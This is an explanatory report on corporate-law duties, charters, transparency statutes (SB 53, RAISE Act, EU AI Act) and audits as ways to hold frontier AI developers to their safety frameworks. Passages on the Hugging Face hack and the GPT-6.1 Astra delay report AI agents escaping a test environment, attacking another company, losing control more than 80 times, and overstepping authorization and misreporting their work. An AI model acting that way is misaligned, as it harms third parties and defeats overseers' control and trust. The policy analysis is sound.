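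An arbitration clause binds shareholders but not the SEC, so the more companies adopt one, the more enforcement depends on the government. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* reports that investors recovered $3.7 billion through class-action settlements in 2024, compared with $345 million through SEC enforcement. Labaton is a law firm that profits from such suits, and payments to investors don't measure how much fraud the SEC deters. Still, a developer whose shareholders can't sue as a class would have to worry mainly about the SEC, which dropped its case over SolarWinds' published security claims.

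## The view that directors' duties and company charters can hold developers to their word

Securities law lets a developer drop a safeguard as long as it describes the change truthfully. Corporate law covers more, because it governs how directors and officers use their power, whatever they tell investors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, whose directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. A company can also write a mission into its charter and give someone inside the company the authority to stop a dangerous release. On this view, a board that has to pay attention to a safety framework matters more than a regulator.

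### What the oversight duty requires

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal referral payments. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them. He also called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder must prove either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Carelessness isn't enough. But bad faith counts as disloyalty, so the charter clauses that usually protect directors from damages for carelessness don't cover it.

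Judges dismissed nearly all of these claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results, though managers had received several. The company replied that it followed federal food rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because routine compliance in the plants didn't mean the board was overseeing food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream.

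In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and after the first crash the directors treated it largely as a public-relations problem. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case.

The case closest to AI testing may be *Clovis* (2019). Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug, and its trial protocol counted only confirmed responses to treatment. Shareholders alleged that the directors did nothing when they saw reports showing that managers were also counting unconfirmed responses. The judge let that claim proceed. Directors who knew that their company was reporting model evaluations in breach of its own test protocol might face a similar claim, although drug trials are much more heavily regulated.

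SolarWinds' shareholders were less successful when they sued its directors over the 2020 breach. They alleged that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity for more than two years beforehand. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was central to the business but dismissed the suit in 2022. He reasoned that the board had assigned oversight of it to two committees, one of which had received a briefing, so the company had a reporting system, even if a poor one. He also doubted that the duty covers risks that don't involve the company breaking the law.

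Procedural rules block many other claims. These claims belong to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring them. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must first show that at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. If the suit succeeds, the money goes to the company.

### A board that hears nothing about its framework

Suppose a developer's framework requires a week of testing before every release. For three years its directors discuss revenue, chips and hiring, but nobody tells them whether staff run the tests, and staff skip them for four releases. Criminals then use one of the untested models to shut down a hospital network, and the developer pays $2 billion to settle the claims.

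A shareholder could argue that the board made no effort at all, as in the Blue Bell case. Severe misuse is plausibly a central risk for a company that sells little besides AI models, especially if it has warned investors of catastrophe. Whether skipping the tests was illegal is harder to settle. If the framework is only company policy, a judge may treat the episode as a business decision that went badly. If a statute requires the developer to follow its published framework, as California's now does for large developers, the board can't defend a knowing breach by arguing that it was profitable. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Vice Chancellor Leo Strine wrote in 2011, in a suit over the Massey mine explosion.

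The directors could easily have protected themselves by getting a short report every quarter on whether staff had followed the framework. This would probably defeat the claim that they had no oversight system, and the shareholder would then have to prove that they consciously ignored warnings. The oversight duty gives a board reason to set up reporting like the quarterly reports in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the reports are true, as an internal audit team would.

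Officers have oversight duties too. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run and must report serious warning signs upward. A head of safety who knew about the four skipped tests and told nobody could therefore be personally liable. But that claim also belongs to the company, and the same judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors.

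In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to gather evidence. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing, can inspect company records before suing, and judges had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. The right now generally covers a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes and board papers. A shareholder can get more only if the company lacks those records or the shareholder meets a demanding test. The change hardly matters in the example above, where the evidence is what the minutes leave out, but it would matter a great deal if an engineer had warned two directors by text message. The same law gave companies legally safer ways to approve deals with directors and controlling shareholders, but skipping a safety test doesn't usually involve such a deal.

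### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware created in 2013, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. Such a company names a public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but the statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

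Suppose a board can either release a model now or test it for three more months at a cost of $1 billion. Directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest may choose either, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the choice. This corporate form therefore protects both cautious and hasty boards, including a cautious board whose shareholders wanted the billion. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion, so the form matters most when directors would otherwise have to get shareholders the best price, as in a sale of the company.

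Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a person harmed by the company's model can't sue on this basis. Together, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. When OpenAI restructured, it valued its nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, so 2 percent would have been worth about $10 billion. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, a holder of 0.0002 percent could sue, but would still have to show that the directors' choice fell outside their wide discretion. Directors who get the balance wrong usually owe no damages.

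The reporting duty is also light. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted its mission, but it doesn't have to tell the public. The form helps by allowing a developer to put safety first, but anyone who wants to require this has to add the requirement to the charter.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trustees hold Class T shares, which carry no right to profits and no vote on most matters, but let the Trust elect directors who will make up a majority of the board. One of those seats has special terms.

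In ordinary votes, by contrast, a single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the voting power, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders decide collectively how to vote it, so they would win even if every other voter opposed them. The public buys Class A shares, while Google and Amazon hold nonvoting Class N shares.

The founders' voting share keeps investors from outvoting them, whether those investors want faster or slower releases. In his reading of the filing on thezvi, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees' votes on such special matters come from Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These employees gain less personally from a high share price than ordinary shareholders do, but they work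 for the founders. Class E expires when Class F does, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to take charge once enough founders have left.

He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its original membership gives this view some support. Of the first five trustees, only Paul Christiano was an AI safety researcher, and he left the next year for a government post. The Trust's power to choose directors is also weaker than it sounds, because the directors it picks owe the same duties as the rest of the board. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, has acknowledged that these directors also have obligations to stockholders.

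The Trust could still matter in a crisis. A board majority that doesn't owe its seats to the founders could refuse to approve a release or replace the chief executive. But the founders could then try to overrule the Trust, and the trustees would know that before they acted.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In December 2024 it proposed separating its business from the nonprofit, which would have been left with charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. The Delaware attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

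The company had leverage of its own, since it had hinted that it might leave California. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025) reports that the state was prepared to sue until OpenAI agreed to several key terms. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 it gave both states written undertakings. The memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these:

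- On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company's charter contains this rule.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
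- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. No other safety promise by a frontier developer comes as close to being binding. The first undertaking also has directors weigh a single consideration instead of balancing several, as they usually would.

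But the undertakings mostly specify who makes safety decisions, not what those decisions must be. None requires OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework or to notify California before rewriting it. The nonprofit also keeps its control only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board can give up.

Who holds these powers matters as much as the powers themselves. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. It also notes that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and that the agreement required only two nonprofit directors to be off that board within a year. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake is more than enough to sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission, but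 the decision to sue would largely rest with those same directors.

The same critics found other weaknesses. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. An unpublished document from September 2024 apparently sets out the committee's full powers. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could lead it to favor speed when caution would serve the public better.

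Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett, however, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

### Acting before a court can

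The best argument for internal governance is that it can act before anyone gets hurt. A safety committee doesn't need a plaintiff, an injury or proof of bad faith to act, and it can see test results that a court might get years later. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorization and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

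But the company made that decision itself, and restraint by managers is weak evidence that a committee could restrain them. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview soon after the restructuring that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI made specific changes. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. So if the committee has never used its power, outsiders can't tell whether it didn't need to or didn't dare to.

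OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt this view. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Powers granted in a charter are less useful than they appear if the board can't use them without destroying the company.

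A power over releases also does not prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The safety committee's remit covers development, so it could have demanded stronger safeguards beforehand. But it would have needed to know about the problem, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

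California subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and Delaware served its own investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California sued both the nonprofit and the company, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published its findings (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

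When something went seriously wrong, California brought its case under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies that never signed a memorandum. The 2025 undertakings may still have strengthened the committee in ways nobody outside can see.

Another problem is that directors of a typical company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so an oversight suit compensates the company for what a disaster cost it, not the hospital that the attackers shut down. If a risky release would make money and break no law, those duties give directors little reason to refuse. OpenAI's nonprofit is an exception because its directors owe duties to the public, and an attorney general can enforce them. But the attorney general still depends on the company for information. OpenAI had promised to give California timely information about its operations before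 their regular meetings, yet the complaint alleges that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but won't give details of all the incidents it knows about.

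## The case for laws that make developers publish a framework and tell the truth about it

California had to ask OpenAI for the facts after the damage was done, and the state says it got few of them. Supporters of transparency laws want to require developers to give the state and the public some of those facts in advance. A developer would still write its own safety framework, because it knows its models better than any official does. But it would have to publish the framework, follow it, report serious incidents and tell the truth about what it has done.

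*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, called this approach "trust but verify". The year before, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release. In September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first American law of its kind.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue for a disclosure law. They argue that AI changes so quickly that a rule written too early may lock in the wrong precautions, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious risks. A disclosure law is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose their reasons for it, government bodies check their claims, and legislators can write better rules later.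 Congress took a similar approach to disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework, so a start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue doesn't need one.

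SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of shares, the one loss that securities law compensates, doesn't count as damage.

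A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
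- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all of this out
- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish this document, and review it at least once a year. Each time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

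SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they have followed their frameworks. This ban is broader than Rule 10b-5 because it applies to companies that have never sold shares to the public, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone traded on the statement or that the company knew it was false. A company can defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

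Some information goes only to the government. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

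The last part of the law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. A large developer must also give employees an anonymous way to report internally, update them monthly on what it has done about a complaint, and share complaints with its officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who receive these complaints would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned them if they were sued over their oversight duty.

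But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The title slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. An engineer on the product team who notices a skipped test can still use that law, though not the new anonymous channel.

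### Whose words the law enforces

In California, a large developer that ignores a sentence in its framework now breaks the law, even if it has never said anything false.

Whether a developer breaks the law then depends almost entirely on how its framework is worded. A developer that promises that outside biologists will spend four weeks trying to get weapons advice from each new model, but ends the testing after three, has violated SB 53. A competitor that promises to use outside experts "where appropriate", decides that none are needed, and releases its model after two days of in-house testing has probably complied. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but the law doesn't require it to use any. SB 53 also doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A framework must cover all ten topics, but one that covered them badly might still be lawful.

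The company can also change what its framework says. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to stop promising to define its safety levels in advance would have been legal under this rule, since its change log gave a reason.

The 30 days also create a gap. A developer could apparently loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. A prosecutor might argue that the developer still had to follow the version on its website, but the statute doesn't clearly settle the point. The report that accompanies each release limits this tactic, because a developer that described its compliance without mentioning the change could be making a misleading statement.

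### A complaint about one ambiguous sentence

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework provides for extra safeguards against models that might deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

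OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards apply only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

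The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous at all.

Good faith might not have protected OpenAI in court, because SB 53's good-faith defense covers false statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. If the framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would still be a violation, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. However, a judge would first have to decide what the wording in OpenAI's framework meant. Because developers write their own frameworks, the easiest way for them to avoid the same dispute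 in future is to use vaguer wording.

The complaint led to no public ruling at the time. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on, or even confirm or deny, any investigation, and only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it at will, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

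### An attack that nobody had to report

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* both report that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July and that SB 53 did not require the company to tell anyone. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

The explanation lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

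1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

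Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The breach was serious, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of event comes close to matching the breach, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but the law also requires deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

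In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web points out that the company hadn't supported the bill until Newsom signed it. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident was also narrow. It covered conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that broke out of its test environment but stayed inside OpenAI's own network might not count. That kind of escape is an early warning that an incident-reporting system ought to collect.

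### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

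MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the act's text with California's. They also dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and adhere to them, much as in California. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline won't help with incidents that the law's definition leaves out.

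New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. If New York's rules spell out how specific a framework has to be, they could leave developers less room for vague promises than SB 53 does, though the department could also decide to do very little.

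### The European Union's version

European law imposes a safety duty that doesn't depend on what the company has promised. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025.

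The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets those duties by other means.

The code's chapter on safety and security also requires each signatory to write a framework, but gives it less freedom than SB 53 does. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company still decides what level of each risk it will accept, but it must do so in advance, and it may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if the risks are within those levels. At least once a year it must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have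 followed it, and send the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. The outside evaluation is not a compliance audit, because the evaluators don't check whether the company kept the other promises in its framework, such as a required sign-off or a security control.

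The public gets less information under the European system than under California's. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model, but companies publish summaries only when doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines. The Commission can therefore conclude that a company fully followed its framework and still did too little.

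| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary |
| Outside testing of models | The company describes its approach | The company describes its approach | The code requires it, with two exceptions |
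| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Can officials reject a weak framework that the company followed? | No | Perhaps, depending on the regulator's rules | Yes |

### How much checking "verify" requires

Singer and colleagues think SB 53 is insufficient and want California to do three more things: build up the organizations and methods for evaluating models and assessing companies' claims, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and capabilities might surge. They also expect some early decisions to shape the system for years, including which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The required level of detail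 may matter most, since a duty to follow a vague framework would require little of a company.

The report's writers are close to the policy, so they know the law well but are not the most detached judges of it. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

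Critics object that SB 53 relies heavily on trust and provides for little verification. The Office of Emergency Services can read a company's summary of its internal risks, but the statute gives it no power to inspect the model, question the staff or demand the evidence behind the summary. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised this objection in September 2026, when Newsom signed her bill to create a state registry of AI auditors. She said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

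The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports both sides. The Midas Project had no special access to OpenAI and could accuse the company only because its framework and safety report were public. SB 53 allowed the group to allege that OpenAI had broken the law, not just that it was hypocritical. But the group could do little more than compare documents. The conclusion that the model lacked long-range autonomy depended on tests OpenAI had chosen and on its own experts' interpretation of the results.

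Critics have a more troubling example in the Hugging Face case. According to California's complaint, as Xinhua reports, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators. Someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known about roughly a third of them. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lied, since SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish every such incident.

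Illinois has added an outside audit requirement to its frontier AI law, and California may also go beyond disclosure. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposals would also expand incident reporting. None of these proposals is law yet, as Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

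## The case for internal controls and a mandatory outside audit

A transparency law lets a state punish a developer for breaking its published framework, but only if someone notices the breach. The staff may not realize they skipped a step, the directors may never hear about it, and outsiders see only what the developer publishes. Financial reporting had the same weakness at the time of the Enron scandal.

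People who want to borrow from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act care most about how developers carry out their safety frameworks. They would have each developer turn its promises into testable procedures. An internal team would test these procedures, a senior officer would certify the results, and an outside auditor would examine the whole process.

### Turning a promise into a control

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to check a company against its framework. A reviewer can use the text as it stands, translate it into a list of controls and check that each one exists, or translate it into processes and rate how mature each one is. The Sarbanes-Oxley approach depends on the list of controls.

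Suppose a company promises in its framework to protect model weights from criminals. Nobody can test that promise directly, but an auditor can test whether only named employees can copy the weights, whether two people approve each copy, and whether someone reviews the alarms that go off when a lot of data leaves the servers. Each of these controls has a person responsible for it and leaves a record.

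A control can fail because it is poorly designed, as when a manager must approve a release but never receives the test results. It can also fail because staff do not follow it, as when the manager receives the results but approves the release without reading them. Auditors check for both problems, because a well-written procedure is little evidence of what staff do in practice.

This exercise also exposes vague promises. A promise to "use outside experts where appropriate" doesn't create a control until the company decides who judges what is appropriate and what that person must write down. Under professional standards for this kind of work, accountants should use criteria precise enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. An auditor who followed those standards might have to report that part of a framework contains nothing to test. That report would embarrass a developer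 that had chosen vague wording to avoid legal trouble, though it would be a weaker deterrent than a fine.

### An internal team that reports to the board

A developer's safety team can't audit the framework, because it runs many of the tests and would be checking its own work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers set up a separate audit team, as is already standard at listed companies and banks. The team's head proposes a plan for the coming months, the board approves it, and the team reports its findings to the board. In the earlier example, where the directors heard nothing about four skipped tests, this team would have been responsible for finding out and telling them.

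Gomez and colleagues divide the team's possible work into three levels:

- Model-level audits check whether tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should, and whether safeguards such as filters work.
- System-level audits check the surroundings of the model, including access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- Governance-level audits check who can approve or stop a release, and whether bad news reaches them.

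Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger. They also cost the most and delay releases the most, and they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance-level audits are cheap and stay valid for longer, but a company with excellent committees can still have a dangerous model. System-level audits fall in between on cost and durability. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI allegedly failed to notice, is a good argument for them, because an internal team could have staged a harmless escape from the test environment beforehand to see whether anyone noticed.

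The team could consist of employees, outsiders or a mixture. Using employees keeps secrets inside the company, but they may hesitate to criticize its founders. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent internal head who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. Their case rests on experience in other industries, since they found little evidence that anyone was yet checking AI developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their frameworks. The European code of practice requires companies to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board, but lets them choose what form the checks take.

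### What an officer would sign

In the earlier example of the switched-off filter, investors struggled to prove fraud because the executives who approved the August report might not have known the filter was off. Officer certification makes a specific person responsible for knowing. Chief executives of listed companies commonly ask the head of each division to sign for that division before they sign for the whole company. If an AI developer did the same, one of the people signing would be a manager who could tell whether the filter was on.

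An executive could reasonably sign the section 302 certificate with the company's risk report in place of its accounts and the framework's controls in place of financial ones. The one new line would state that staff ran the tests the framework requires, apart from any exceptions listed in the report. This wording would matter because no honest executive could certify that a model is safe without qualifying the statement until it meant nothing.

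An executive who signed this honestly and turned out to be wrong would not have lied, but one who signed after reading an engineer's warning about a skipped test would find it harder to explain why they signed.

### What an outsider adds, and how much to believe

Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. In research on other workplaces, employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers. A credible review could also reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have already released, so evidence that a rival kept its safeguards might ease the pressure to drop their own.

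Outside reviews take up the time of engineers, lawyers and senior managers, and a mistaken review can give everyone false confidence. Reviewers also learn where a company's security is weak, which is itself a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, but that figure covers outside firms in general, so it doesn't measure the risk from auditors. Banks and cloud providers already manage this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

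A review can also be nearly worthless. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues outline, a Big Four accounting firm reads policies and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't hold back any release until the result is in. In the most thorough version, an accounting firm and technical experts examine code, monitoring systems and incident records against a full list of controls. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain steps until it complies in key areas. After either review, a company could truthfully tell customers that an outsider had reviewed its compliance.

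*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale to keep the two apart. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties that the company claims | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
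| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence and less of the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, if it isn't hiding anything important | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Very little on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | The same with more confidence, though a serious deception could still succeed | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a dishonest company | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

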